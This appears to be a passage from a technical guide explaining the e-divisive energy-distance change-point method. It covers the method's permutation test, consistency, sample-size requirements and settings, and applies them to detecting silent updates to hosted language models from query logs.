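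If each side of the split must have at least two values and the second sample runs to the end of the sequence, six values cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.1. Splitting them three and three allows 20 groupings, and swapping the two groups leaves the score unchanged, so at least 2 of the 20 must tie for the highest score. Eight values can give a lower p-value. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 5, 6, 5, 6 gives 2/70, or about 0.029.

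### When one change hides another

Comparing everything before a split with everything after it can fail if there are several changes. *Nonparametric Detection of Multiple Location-Scale Change Points via Wild Binary Segmentation* (2021) gives the example of a sequence whose mean changes after 100, 110 and 120 observations. All three changes are obvious, but no single split leaves two sides with very different means, so a method that tests one split at a time may report no changes.

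A reverted update produces a pattern like 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, which changes after the second value and changes back after the fourth. If the sequence is split after the second value, the later side holds two fives and two zeros, and $\hat{Q}$ is only 2.22.

Matteson and James's remedy is to let the second sample end early. They search over two positions, the split $\tau$ and an end point $\kappa$ (the Greek letter kappa), and choose

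$$(\hat\tau,\hat\kappa) = \arg\max_{\tau<\kappa\le T}\; \hat{Q}\big(\{Z_1,\dots,Z_\tau\},\,\{Z_{\tau+1},\dots,Z_\kappa\}\big) .$$

In the sequence 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, setting $\kappa=4$ compares the first two zeros with only the two fives, which raises the score from 2.22 to 10. The end point only helps the method detect the first change. If the test is significant, the method splits the sequence at $\hat\tau$ and ignores $\hat\kappa$, so it must find the change back to zero in a later round.

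The gain can be large in a real log. Suppose a 90-day log holds 100 replies a day, and the provider introduces an update after day 30 and reverts it after day 36. If the second sample has to run to day 90, the best split is at day 36, where replies to the updated model make up a sixth of the earlier side and none of the later side. The expected score there is

$$\frac{3600\times 5400}{9000}\times\Big(\frac16\Big)^2\Delta = 60\Delta .$$

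With $\kappa$ at day 36, the method can compare 3,000 replies from the old model with 600 from the updated one, and the expected score is $500\Delta$. The wider search also makes a high score more likely by chance, but the permutation test repeats the same search on every shuffled sequence, so the comparison between the observed and shuffled scores stays fair.

The direction of time matters because the first sample always starts at the beginning of the segment, while the second can stop before the segment ends. Take the sequence 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 5, with at least two observations required in each sample. The method can drop the final 5 and compare three zeros with two tens, for a score of 24. Only 2 of the 60 distinct orderings score that high, so the p-value is 0.033. In the reversed sequence, 5, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, the method cannot drop the 5 because it comes first. The best score falls to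 20, which 14 of the 60 orderings reach, and the p-value rises to 0.23. The difference is this large because there are so few observations, but reversing a longer log can also change a borderline result.

### Splitting again, and knowing when to stop

To count the changes, e-divisive repeats the search on the segments it has already found. In each round it does the following.

1. Search every current segment for its best pair $(\tau,\kappa)$.
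2. Take the pair with the highest $\hat{Q}$ over all segments as the next candidate.
3. Shuffle the observations within each segment, without moving any across a boundary, and repeat steps 1 and 2 on the shuffled data.
4. Repeat step 3 for a total of $R$ shuffles, and count how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the candidate.
5. If the p-value is below the chosen level, such as 0.05, accept the change point and start a new round. Otherwise discard the candidate and stop.

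Once e-divisive has accepted a change point, it shuffles replies only within segments, because it is now testing for further changes. Replies from before and after an accepted change point are not exchangeable, and mixing them would erase the differences already found.

Matteson and James calculate the p-value as the count in step 4 divided by $R+1$. If no shuffle matches the candidate, this gives a p-value of zero, which is stronger evidence than 499 shuffles can provide. The algorithm in *ecp* (James and Matteson, 2013), the paper describing their software, adds one to the count, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/500, or 0.002.

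The software's demonstration uses 400 simulated numbers in four blocks of 100. The mean is 0 in the first two blocks and 2 in the last two, and the standard deviations are 1, 3, 1 and 4. The first round placed a change at observation 201, where the mean shifts, with a p-value of 0.002. The next two rounds found changes at 308 ($p=0.002$) and 108 ($p=0.010$), both seven observations late. The fourth candidate was at 358, where nothing had changed. All of the first five shuffles scored at least as high, so the software stopped there without running the other 494. With $\alpha=2$ instead, it missed both changes in spread and reported a false change at 358.

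The software reports a change point as the first observation of the new segment, while the formula for $\hat\tau$ above gives the last observation of the old one. Apache Otava's *Change Point Detection*, the documentation of an open-source tool that uses a version of e-divisive to find slowdowns in software, warns that both conventions are in use. In a log with one observation a day, confusing the two conventions shifts an estimated change by a day.

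Because e-divisive chooses the highest score over all segments, an erratic segment can keep it from detecting a change in a steadier one. With $\alpha=1$, $\hat{Q}$ has the same units as the observations, so scores due to chance are ten times as high in a segment where the observations vary ten times as much. Suppose an update in June makes reply lengths far more erratic, and a smaller update occurred in the steady period before it. After e-divisive splits the log in June, the highest scores in the shuffled data will mostly come from the erratic segment. The earlier update's score may fall short of them, although the update would be significant in a test of the steady segment alone.

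### Why the method shuffles instead of using a table

Unlike many tests, e-divisive cannot use a critical value from a published table, because the distribution of $\hat{Q}$ depends on the unknown distribution of the replies. Matteson and James stated without proof that, if nothing changes, the distribution of $\hat{Q}$ at a given split approaches a fixed distribution as the samples grow. Biau, Bleakley and Mason (2015) proved this in *Long signal change-point detection* and identified the limit as a weighted sum of squared normal variables, with each square shifted to average zero. The weights depend on how the replies vary.

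Ratnasingam divides $\hat{Q}$ by an estimate of its scale and derives a standard normal limit instead. The two results conflict because a weighted sum of squares is generally skewed, and dividing it by a constant does not remove the skew. The permutation test depends on neither result. It requires only exchangeable observations and is valid for short records as well as long ones.

Taking the highest score over all splits causes a further problem, because splits near the ends of an unchanged record keep producing higher scores by chance as the record gets longer. In *On changepoint detection in functional data using empirical energy distance*, Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2023) analyse the version with $\alpha=2$ under a family of scaling factors that give more or less weight to these splits. They exclude the limiting case, which is the factor e-divisive uses, because the highest score then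 has no finite limit.

The permutation test accounts for this automatically, because shuffled records show the same effect at their ends. A minimum segment length also removes the most extreme splits. The factor's advantage is greater sensitivity to early and late changes. Boniece and colleagues find that, with the factor that discounts the ends most, a change of fixed size must lie at least about $\sqrt{T}$ observations from either end to be detected, or 100 observations in a log of 10,000. That distance shrinks as the factor approaches the one in e-divisive.

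### Running time

A direct calculation of $\hat{Q}$ adds up every distance again for every candidate split. The usual shortcut is to compute all the distances once and update the sums as the split moves. In the worked example, the distances across the split add up to 30 after the second value. Moving the third value, 0, to the earlier side removes its distances to the first two values (1 in total) from this sum and adds its distances to the last three (16 in total), giving $30-1+16=45$.

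With this shortcut, searching all pairs $(\tau,\kappa)$ takes time proportional to $T^2$, and finding $k$ change points takes time proportional to $kT^2$. Ingo (2025), in *8 Years of Optimizing Apache Otava*, points out that this estimate omits the permutation test, which takes most of the running time because every shuffle repeats the search. With $R$ shuffles, the time is proportional to $kT^2R$, or $kT^3R$ without the shortcut. In Ingo's comparison, the shortcut alone made the program 54 times faster.

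A log of 5,000 replies has about 12.5 million pairs $(\tau,\kappa)$ to score. Each round searches once for the candidate and up to 499 times for the shuffles. If the log has three change points, e-divisive runs four rounds, the last of which finds no significant change, for a total of up to 25 billion scores. The true number is smaller because the segments shrink after each split and the software can end a test early. In 2015, Biau and colleagues reported that e-divisive took eight minutes to find and test one change among 5,000 observations. Their own method took eight seconds because it simulates the limiting distribution instead of shuffling the data.

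Memory also limits how many replies e-divisive can handle. A full table of distances for 10,000 replies has 100 million entries and takes up 800 megabytes at the usual 8 bytes per entry. James and Matteson advise against using e-divisive on more than several thousand observations. An analyst with a log of a million queries therefore has to sample the log or average the replies by hour or day first.

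### What the consistency theorems guarantee

Methods that split a sequence in two and then split the parts require, above all, that the best single split of a segment with several changes fall on one of them. *LABS* (Fryzlewicz, 2026) shows that this can fail, using a line that rises for 200 observations, stays level for 200 and falls for 200. The standard statistic for a single change of slope is highest near observation 300, halfway between the two real changes, so the first split falls where the slope does not change.

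Energy distance does have this property for abrupt changes between stable distributions. Suppose the distribution is $F$ up to a fraction $a$ of the record, then $G$ up to a fraction $b$, then $H$. For a split at fraction $g$ between the two changes, with the second sample running to the end,

$$\frac{\hat{Q}}{T} \;\to\; a^2\,\mathcal{E}(F,G)\,\frac{1-g}{g} \;+\; (1-b)^2\,\mathcal{E}(G,H)\,\frac{g}{1-g} \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

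Both fractions are convex in $g$, so their sum is highest at one end of the interval, where a real change lies. Splits before $a$ or after $b$ also score lower than a split at the nearest real change. The same reasoning applies to any end point $\kappa$, so it covers the full search.

Matteson and James prove a similar statement for the unscaled energy distance. Their proof has a gap because it assumes that a cross term is positive, when it can be negative. The scaling factor closes the gap by turning that term into the constant above, whose sign does not matter.

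They use this property to prove two theorems about where the estimated change points fall. Both assume that the observations are independent, that their dimension is fixed and that $E|Z|^\alpha$ is finite. Both also assume a fixed number of changes at fixed fractions of the record, so every segment grows in proportion as the record grows. If there is one change, after a fraction $\gamma$ of the record, the first theorem says that

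$$\frac{\hat\tau}{T} \to \gamma$$

with probability one. The second theorem extends this to several changes. The first estimate converges to one of the true fractions, and repeating the argument on the resulting segments brings the first $k$ estimates to the $k$ true ones.

The guarantee therefore concerns the error as a fraction of the record, not as a number of observations. It would allow an error of $\sqrt{T}$ observations, which is 100 replies in a log of 10,000 and 1,000 in a log of a million. Matteson and James give no rate of convergence, because the rate would depend on the unknown distributions.

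Boniece and colleagues' results suggest that the error is often much smaller. For a shift in the mean, with $\alpha=2$, they find a typical error on the order of $(\sigma/\delta)^2$ observations, where $\delta$ is the size of the shift and $\sigma$ measures the noise. This is about 4 observations for a shift of half a standard deviation and about 100 for a shift of a tenth, however long the log is. They prove this result for small shifts and a slightly different scaling factor, so it is only a guide to e-divisive with $\alpha=1$.

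The theorems assume that every segment grows with the record. An analyst can satisfy this assumption by sending more probes each day over the same 90 days, because an update that is live for six days will still account for a fifteenth of the replies. The theorems do not cover a log that runs for more days, because the six-day segment gains no replies and becomes a smaller share of the record. A longer log also contains more changes, about twice as many over twice as many months if the provider updates its model at a steady rate.

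### Spurious change points

Even with unlimited data, e-divisive sometimes reports too many changes. Once it has found every real change, it still runs another test, and a test at the 5% level wrongly finds a change 5% of the time. Each false change leads to one more test, with the same risk. If every test is exact, the number $N$ of spurious change points follows a geometric distribution,

$$P(N=j) = 0.95\times 0.05^{\,j}, \qquad j=0,1,2,\dots$$

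The average number of spurious change points is $0.05/0.95$, or about 0.053. The chance of at least one is 5%, and the chance of two or more is 0.25%.

At a fixed significance level, e-divisive is consistent for the locations of changes but not for their number, although Matteson and James describe it as consistent for both. The estimated number is still too high about one time in twenty, however many replies the analyst collects. To make the count consistent, the analyst would have to lower the significance level as the log grows.

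The risk of a false report also grows with the number of analyses. On average, a monitor that runs e-divisive on 100 endpoints that never change will report at least one change on about five of them. If an analyst tests 20 probes separately on one unchanged endpoint, and the probes' replies are independent, the chance of at least one false report is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

Only the first test is exact, and only if the observations are exchangeable, an assumption that correlated replies break. Later tests treat the boundaries already found as if they were known in advance, although the method chose them because the data on either side differed greatly. A boundary may also be slightly off. In the demonstration with four blocks, the estimate at 108 left the first seven observations of the second block at the end of the first segment. Those seven came from a wider distribution than the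 rest, so the segment was not exchangeable. With a larger error, the next round might have reported the same change again.

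## How many replies it takes to detect a change

After a lasting change, collecting more replies raises e-divisive's score $\hat Q$ but leaves the scores from shuffled replies roughly unchanged, so the change eventually becomes detectable. The number of replies needed depends on the energy distance $\mathcal{E}$ between the old and new replies.

With $n$ replies on each side of the change, the scaling factor $mn/(m+n)$ is $n/2$. The estimate of the energy distance is correct on average, so the expected score is

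$$E[\hat Q] = \frac{n}{2}\,\mathcal{E} .$$

Let $c$ be the score that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time. At a given split, $c$ hardly depends on $n$ once the samples are large. The real score will usually exceed $c$ once $n$ is well above $2c/\mathcal{E}$, so the number of replies needed is proportional to $1/\mathcal{E}$.

For small changes, the energy distance is proportional to the square of the change. It is $\sqrt2\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2$ for first tokens, and about $\delta^2/\sqrt\pi$ for normally distributed numbers whose mean shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations. In both cases, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many replies.

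### A probe with two answers

Suppose a probe's first token is "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and an update moves the split to 90/10. In one-hot form, the energy distance is

$$\mathcal{E} = \sqrt2\,(0.4^2+0.4^2) \approx 0.45 .$$

With 100 replies on each side, the expected score is $50 \times 0.4525$, or about 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 7.

For a probe with two answers, the scores that arise by chance have a simple form. If the probability of "yes" stays at $p$, then in large samples

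$$\hat Q \approx 2\sqrt2\,p(1-p)\,(\chi^2-1),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the square of a standard normal variable, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. At $p=0.5$ this makes the threshold $0.707 \times 2.84$, or about 2.0. The permutation test would use a slightly lower threshold, about 1.7, because it shuffles old and new replies together and the pooled answers split 70/30.

Those thresholds apply to a split chosen in advance. For 200 replies with at least 30 on each side, searching for the best split raises the threshold to roughly 5, and letting the second sample end before the last reply raises it further. A score of 22.6 is still well above this higher threshold.

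Detecting this change takes fewer than 100 replies on each side. When there are only two possible answers, the permutation test at a fixed split amounts to a comparison of two proportions, so the textbook power calculation applies. With about 20 to 25 replies on each side, the test detects the change four times out of five. Searching for the split roughly doubles the number of replies needed, so an analyst who sends the probe once an hour needs about two days of replies from before the update and two from after it.

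The two sides can differ in length. If the provider reverts the update after only $m$ replies, the factor $mn/(m+n)$ stays below $m$, however long the rest of the log is. Extending the baseline beyond $m$ replies therefore at most doubles the expected score. Fifty replies from the updated model and a very long baseline give the same expected score, 22.6, as 100 replies on each side.

### When only some replies come from the new model

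A provider may send only a share $e$ of requests to the new model, either during a roll-out or because of a routing error. The mixture formula from the previous section then gives

$$\mathcal{E}_e = e^2\,\mathcal{E},$$

so the number of replies needed grows as $1/e^2$. For the probe that moves from 50/50 to 90/10, the figures are as follows.

| Share from the new model | Energy distance | Expected score with 100 a side | Replies a side for a score of 22.6 |
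|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 | 22.6 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 5.7 | 400 |
| 16% | 0.012 | 0.58 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 0.0045 | 0.23 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.000045 | 0.0023 | 1,000,000 |

At a share of 10%, the answers move only from 50/50 to 54/46. With 100 replies a side and a split point known in advance, the test would flag this change about 9% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected if nothing had changed. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 2,450 replies a side. That is slightly more than 100 times the earlier number, because answers that split 54/46 vary more than answers that split 90/10. Doubling that number to allow for the search means a probe sent once an hour would need almost seven months of replies on each side.

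If the affected requests have something in common, the analyst can detect the change with far fewer replies by analysing those requests separately. Suppose the new model answers only coding questions, which make up a tenth of the log. Detecting the change from the whole log takes about 2,450 replies on each side of it. Using only the coding questions takes 20 to 25 replies on each side, or a log of 200 to 250. In general, isolating the affected requests cuts the required length of the log by a factor of $1/e$, where $e$ is the fraction of requests affected. However, the analyst has to choose the subset without first searching for one that happens to show a change.

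Miao and colleagues found the same square law with a different method. They simulated relays that send a fixed share of requests to a substitute model, then estimated that share by comparing the replies with stored records of 16 candidate models. At a true share of one half, the typical error was about 0.061 with 50 replies to each of five probes and 0.030 with 200. With 500, it was below 0.02 at every share shown. The error halves when the number of replies quadruples, so telling a share of 5% from zero takes about four times as many replies as telling 10% from zero. Their estimate relies on a record of how the substitute normally answers, whereas e-divisive uses only the log itself.

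### Which kinds of change are easy to find

Matteson and James tested e-divisive on simulated sequences whose first and last thirds followed a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the middle third, they changed the mean, the variance or the heaviness of the tails. To change the tails, they used Student's $t$-distribution, which produces extreme values more often when it has fewer degrees of freedom. They set a minimum segment length of 30 and generated 1,000 sequences for each setting.

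The table gives their average Rand index, on which a perfect segmentation scores 1 and finding no change scores about 0.33. The energy distances can be calculated from the distributions but do not appear in their paper.

| Middle third | Energy distance | 150 observations | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1 | 0.54 | 0.950 | 0.972 | 0.987 |
| Mean 2 | 1.94 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Variance 2 | 0.040 | 0.907 | 0.929 | 0.968 |
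| Variance 5 | 0.26 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Variance 10 | 0.60 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| $t$, 2 degrees of freedom | 0.045 | 0.841 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| $t$, 8 degrees of freedom | 0.002 | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.743 |
| $t$, 16 degrees of freedom | 0.0005 | 0.835 | 0.791 | 0.735 |

The method did well on shifts in mean and variance, and its scores rose with the length of the sequence. It came close to PELT, which is designed for such shifts. It did worse on changes in tail shape, where all three scores were lower at 600 observations than at 150.

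Changes in the tails of a distribution are hard to detect partly because they can produce very small energy distances. Replacing the normal distribution with a $t$-distribution with 16 degrees of freedom gives a distance about a thousand times smaller than moving the mean by one standard deviation. Switching to a $t$-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom gives about the same distance as doubling the variance, yet it scored much lower. Its occasional huge values also make high scores more common in the shuffled data, which raises the threshold.

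The scores for the subtler changes look too high. With 16 degrees of freedom and 600 observations, each segment has 200 observations, so the expected $\hat Q$ for two neighbouring segments is $100 \times 0.0005$, or 0.05, which is far too small to detect. The method should have found no change in about 95% of the runs, and the average score should have been close to 0.33 instead of 0.735. The score for the doubled variance at 150 observations also looks doubtful, because the expected $\hat Q$ is only about 1.

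The reported standard errors raise the same question. The average of 1,000 values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard error above 0.016, but some of the standard errors for tail shape are as high as 0.025. The averages may leave out runs in which the method reported no change. A minimum length of 30 would then explain the falling scores, because it leaves much less room for badly placed change points in 150 observations than in 600. If so, the scores show how accurately e-divisive places the changes it finds, but are a poor guide to how often it finds them.

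Changes in correlation were also hard to detect. In these simulations, each observation was a pair of numbers that were uncorrelated in the first and last thirds of the series and correlated in the middle third.

| Correlation in the middle third | Energy distance | 300 observations | 600 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.712 | 0.652 | 0.658 |
| 0.7 | 0.034 | 0.758 | 0.650 | 0.633 |
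| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.769 | 0.806 | 0.958 |

E-divisive segmented the data well only with the strongest correlation and the longest sequences. At a correlation of 0.7 with 900 observations, a kernel-based method scored 0.974 and e-divisive scored 0.633, so the change was detectable. These averages are also rough. The two-dimensional cases in Matteson and James's simulation on dimension repeat the setting with a correlation of 0.9 and 600 observations twice. They scored 0.930 and 0.822, compared with 0.806 in this table.

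In a query log, an update that makes replies longer on average is much easier to detect than one that leaves the average alone and produces an occasional very long reply. To detect rare extremes, an analyst can record whether each reply exceeds, say, 1,000 words, which turns a change in how often they occur into a change in the mean. Similarly, the product of two standardised features has a mean equal to their correlation, so adding that product to the feature vector turns a change in correlation into a change in the mean.

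### How large the differences are between real models

The size of $\mathcal{E}$ for an actual update has to be measured. Swapping one model for another usually produces a large difference. Miao and colleagues compared fresh replies with a stored reference of 1,000 replies to each probe. With only 10 new replies to each of five probes, their test was right about 98% of the time when the advertised model was DeepSeek Flash and 92% when it was GLM-5.3. It was almost always right for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. With 50 replies per probe, accuracy exceeded 99.5% for all four models, and one such check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Because the reference is so long, each new reply counts nearly twice as much as it would against a baseline the same size as the new sample.

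*One Token Is Enough* (2026) covers many more models, using one-token replies from 165 of them to ten tasks in four languages. With about 120 queries, the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, was 10.6%. The full set of tasks, which took nearly 2,000 requests per model, lowered it only to 7.3%. Some pairs of models are presumably so alike on these tasks that extra replies only slowly make them easier to tell apart.

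Changing a system prompt can have a large effect or almost none. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same, altered its instructions or settings, and ran 100 checks of 250 replies for each alteration. After mild alterations, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, the test flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 31% of checks. It flagged DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of checks when the instructions asked for direct answers, lowercase or JSON format. After the most drastic alterations, such as a new persona or an instruction to prefer the last option, it flagged GPT-6 Sol in every check. But Claude and DeepSeek each had at least one drastic alteration that the test never flagged. Whether the test detects a silent update to a system prompt could therefore depend on which probe is used.

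Gao and colleagues found that detection was similarly uneven when the weights were stored at lower precision. Their test used 250 replies from each version of a model and had a false alarm rate of about 5%. It detected a cut to 8 bits every time in the two largest Llama models, 79% of the time in Llama-3 8B, and 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false alarm rate. It detected a cut to 4 bits every time in Llama-3.1 8B, but only 12% of the time in Gemma-2 9B.

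The same researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples. The test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the examples, or 42 training steps. It did so even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were fragments of Wikipedia, so a log may reveal an update aimed at a quite different use of the model than the one it records.

Their results are relevant to e-divisive because their test uses a closely related statistic. That statistic counts the positions at which two replies differ, which is half the squared distance between the replies' joined one-hot vectors. For a given prompt, it is therefore half the energy distance with $\alpha=2$. For single tokens, $\alpha=1$ gives the same quantity apart from a constant, so e-divisive on one-token replies would measure the same difference. It would need a higher threshold, though, because it also has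 to search for the date of the change.

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare methods on small changes. It takes an open model and produces 58 altered versions, some barely different from the original. It alters the model by fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 conversations, fine-tuning with LoRA (a cheaper technique that trains a small set of added parameters), setting some weights to zero, or adding random noise to all the weights. The researchers applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 altered versions.

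They scored each method by how well its statistic separates altered versions from the original. The score is the probability that comparing the original with an altered version gives a larger value than comparing the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. They also calculated what each test would cost to run hourly for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | New replies per test | Score | Cost per year |
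|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 10 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Small MMLU test | 1,000 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | 0.670 | $146 |

Logprob tracking compares the average logprobs of one-token replies to the prompt "x". The MMLU test compares accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from an exam benchmark, each asked ten times. Model Equality Testing, a method from Gao and colleagues, does less well here because most of these changes are smaller than those in their study.

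The methods differ most clearly when the alteration sets weights to zero. To score 0.9, Model Equality Testing needed half of the weights to be zeroed, the MMLU test needed a sixteenth, and logprob tracking needed a thousandth or less. The same change stands out from the noise far more in logprobs than in sampled tokens.

In their later study, Chauvin and colleagues tested border inputs on nine models, using an extended version of the benchmark. Five border inputs with three new replies each scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. At that price, the best competing method that uses only the text of replies, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, scored 0.61. Reaching 0.88 with that method cost $67 a year. Border inputs still scored 0.87 for models fine-tuned on a single example.

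The study also found that ten replies to each of five border inputs worked better than 50 replies to one. If the update affected all five inputs equally, splitting the replies would make e-divisive less sensitive. Adding the five scores multiplies the signal by five and the noise by about $\sqrt5$, so each input would need nearly half as many replies as a single input used alone, and the total would roughly double. In practice, an update affects some inputs much more than others, and using several protects against relying on one that barely changes.

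Every method in the first study had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning ($4.3\times10^{-9}$ against $1.3\times10^{-5}$). If both steps moved the weights in the same direction, a method based on sampled tokens would need about nine million times as many replies to detect the LoRA step. No realistic log contains that many replies, although so small an update would also be very unlikely to affect a user.

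A TinyChange score averages results over easy and nearly impossible cases, so it is not a detection rate. A method with a score of 0.9 may still miss many changes when the threshold is strict enough to keep false alarms rare. The score also describes one small test, whereas an offline analysis can use the whole log. Collecting three replies to each of five border inputs every hour produces 2,520 replies in a week.

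### Controlled trials with energy distance

Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor is the closest system to e-divisive because it also uses energy distance. It calculates the distance separately for each prompt and adds up the results, and its permutation test shuffles replies only with other replies to the same prompt.

In the researchers' trials on their own server, the monitor detected every change in the next hourly batch of 800 requests, except a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 batches (14,400 requests). The changes it detected in the first batch included a switch from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B and a cut in the precision of Qwen2.5-14B. Each change set off exactly one alarm. The paper gives no detection rates over repeated trials, so the 18 batches are only a rough sign that the temperature change was hard to detect.

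For a probe with two possible answers, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 would shift a 70/30 split only to about 73/27 and leave a 50/50 split unchanged. The energy distance for the 70/30 probe would be about 0.0023, roughly 190 times smaller than for a change from 50/50 to 90/10. Even an analyst who knew the date of the change would need about 3,900 replies from each side of it to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

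E-divisive might need fewer than 18 batches to detect the same change. Stability Monitor compares each new batch with one baseline of 800 replies and then combines the p-values, so the individual comparisons don't get stronger with time. E-divisive would compare all the replies before the change with all the replies after it. With ten batches on each side, the expected score would be ten times as high as with one. But e-divisive would also have to search for the date of the change, and the log would need a long stable stretch before that date.

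None of these studies used e-divisive, but the sample size law also applies to it because the law follows from the statistic. The broad ordering very probably applies too: a swapped model is easy to detect, a slight change in temperature is hard to detect, and the difficulty of detecting lower precision depends on the model. The detection rates do not apply, because they depend on each study's prompts, threshold and method of representing replies.

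An analyst can estimate the detection rate for a particular log by planting a change in it. This requires a stretch of the log with no sign of an update and a second set of replies to the same prompts, for example from an older version of the model. The analyst picks a date in the stretch, replaces a chosen share of the replies after it with replies from the second set, runs e-divisive, and repeats this a few hundred times with different random selections. The share of runs with a change point near that date estimates the detection rate for a difference of that size. Running the same procedure without replacing any replies gives the false alarm rate.

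## Choosing settings, and other methods for the same job

E-divisive requires the user to choose four settings. In most of their examples, Matteson and James used an exponent of 1, a minimum segment length of 30, 499 shuffles and a significance level of 0.05. According to RDocumentation's *e.divisive*, an older version of their software has the same defaults, except that it uses 199 shuffles. These values suit simulated sequences of a few hundred independent observations, but a query log may need different ones.

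### The exponent

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much weight extreme replies get. Suppose typical replies are 1 unit apart and one stray reply lies 100 units from the rest. Its distance counts as 1,000 at $\alpha=1.5$, as 100 at $\alpha=1$ and as 10 at $\alpha=0.5$. If the exponent is too high, a few strays can hide a small shift in all the other replies. If it is close to 0, every nonzero distance counts as about 1, so a 200-word reply is almost as far from a 201-word reply as from a 2,000-word one.

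Between these extremes, the choice of $\alpha$ matters little. Matteson and James got similar results with 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Zhang, James and Matteson (2017), in *Pruning and Nonparametric Multiple Change Point Detection*, had to lower $\alpha$ to 0.09 for a sequence with extremely heavy tails, because the average distance is infinite at higher exponents. Their energy-based method did worse than its competitors on that sequence. This problem is rare in query logs, since one-hot vectors are bounded and providers cap the length of replies. An analyst can usually leave $\alpha$ at 1, and take the logarithm of reply length if a few very long replies dominate.

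### The minimum segment length

E-divisive cannot place two change points closer together than the minimum segment length. With a minimum of 30 and $r$ observations a day, it can detect two updates separately only if they are at least $30/r$ days apart. It also cannot find an update in the first or last 30 observations.

The six dates on which Anthropic changed Claude Code in 2026 span 47 days, and the closest two, April 7 and April 10, are three days apart. With daily observations and a minimum of 30 between change points, e-divisive could report at most two of the six. Hourly observations would put 72 between April 7 and April 10, so the minimum would not rule out any of the dates.

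Grok's faulty update of July 2025 was live for 16 hours, so hourly sampling would give 16 observations of it. With a minimum segment size of 30, the shortest segment containing all 16 would also include 14 ordinary observations. By the mixture formula, this reduces the energy distance to $(16/30)^2$, or 28%, of its full value. The larger segment gets more weight in the score, but even with a long baseline, the score is only about half of what a minimum of 16 would allow.

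If the replies are exchangeable, a low minimum segment length does not cause more false alarms, because e-divisive searches the shuffled records with the same minimum. But very short segments vary a lot, so chance produces higher scores, which makes longer-lasting changes harder to detect. If neighbouring replies are correlated, short runs of similar replies can also look like updates.

Daly, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions*, chose a minimum segment length of 3 at the database company MongoDB because they wanted early warnings. In a small sample of the resulting change points, they traced one to a single outlier. Zhang and colleagues used a minimum of about $1.5\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ observations, which is 30 for 400 observations and about 120 for 6,000. In a 90-day log of 6,000 replies, 120 replies cover about 1.8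 days.

### Shuffles and the significance level

With too few shuffles, the result depends on the random numbers. A candidate change point whose exact p-value is 0.04 should pass at the 5% level, but it passes in about 64% of runs with 99 shuffles, in 85% with 499, and in practically all with 9,999. Ingo reports that every practical implementation he has seen uses only 100, and recommends at least 1,000.

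In *Hunter*, Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues (2023) ran MongoDB's implementation 100 times on the same series of test results. It found four changes in 43 of the runs, three in 50 and none in the other 7. Fixing the random seed would make such a result repeatable but no more accurate. An analyst who plans to publish a finding should increase the number of shuffles until the number of changes found stays the same from seed to seed.

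The number of shuffles also limits how strict the test can be. If an analyst tests 20 probes and divides the 5% significance level equally among them, each p-value must be at most 0.0025. With 199 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so no probe could show a significant change. With 499 it is 0.002, which is low enough.

Lowering the significance level reduces spurious change points but misses more real updates. For a single comparison at a known date, keeping an 80% chance of detection takes about 50% more replies at the 1% level than at 5%, and more than twice as many at 0.1% as at 5%. E-divisive also stops at the first candidate that fails the significance test, so at a strict level one borderline candidate can keep it from testing any others. This is probably why 7 of the 100 runs reported no changes.

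The user can also fix the number of change points, in which case the software skips the tests. This is useful for exploring a log, but the output will contain that many change points whether or not anything changed.

### Logs that are too long

For 100,000 replies, the table of distances has 10 billion entries and needs 80 gigabytes, or 40 if the program stores each pair only once. E-divisive is also slow on long series. On Zhang and colleagues' desktop computer, it took 5 seconds for 400 observations and 31 minutes for 6,000. If the time grows with the square of the length, 100,000 replies would take about six days.

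Suppose the 100,000 replies arrived evenly over 90 days. Averaging their vectors by hour leaves 2,160 observations, and averaging by day leaves 90. Hourly averaging loses little sensitivity to a lasting shift in the mean, because each average combines about 46 replies and so varies 6.8 times less than a single reply, which makes up for the smaller number of observations. Keeping one reply in 46 at random would also leave about 2,160 observations, but the smallest detectable shift would be 6.8 times as large as with hourly averages.

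Grouping makes the estimated dates of changes less precise, and it can leave too few points for the minimum segment length. With 90 daily averages and a minimum of 30, e-divisive can find at most two changes. Averages also hide any update that doesn't change the mean. If half of the replies become 50 words longer and the other half 50 words shorter, the average length stays the same.

An analyst can recover some of the information lost by grouping by recording each group's standard deviation, or its share of replies above 1,000 words, alongside the mean. For the first token of replies to a single probe, averaging the one-hot vectors gives each token's share of the group, so grouping loses only the timing within each group.

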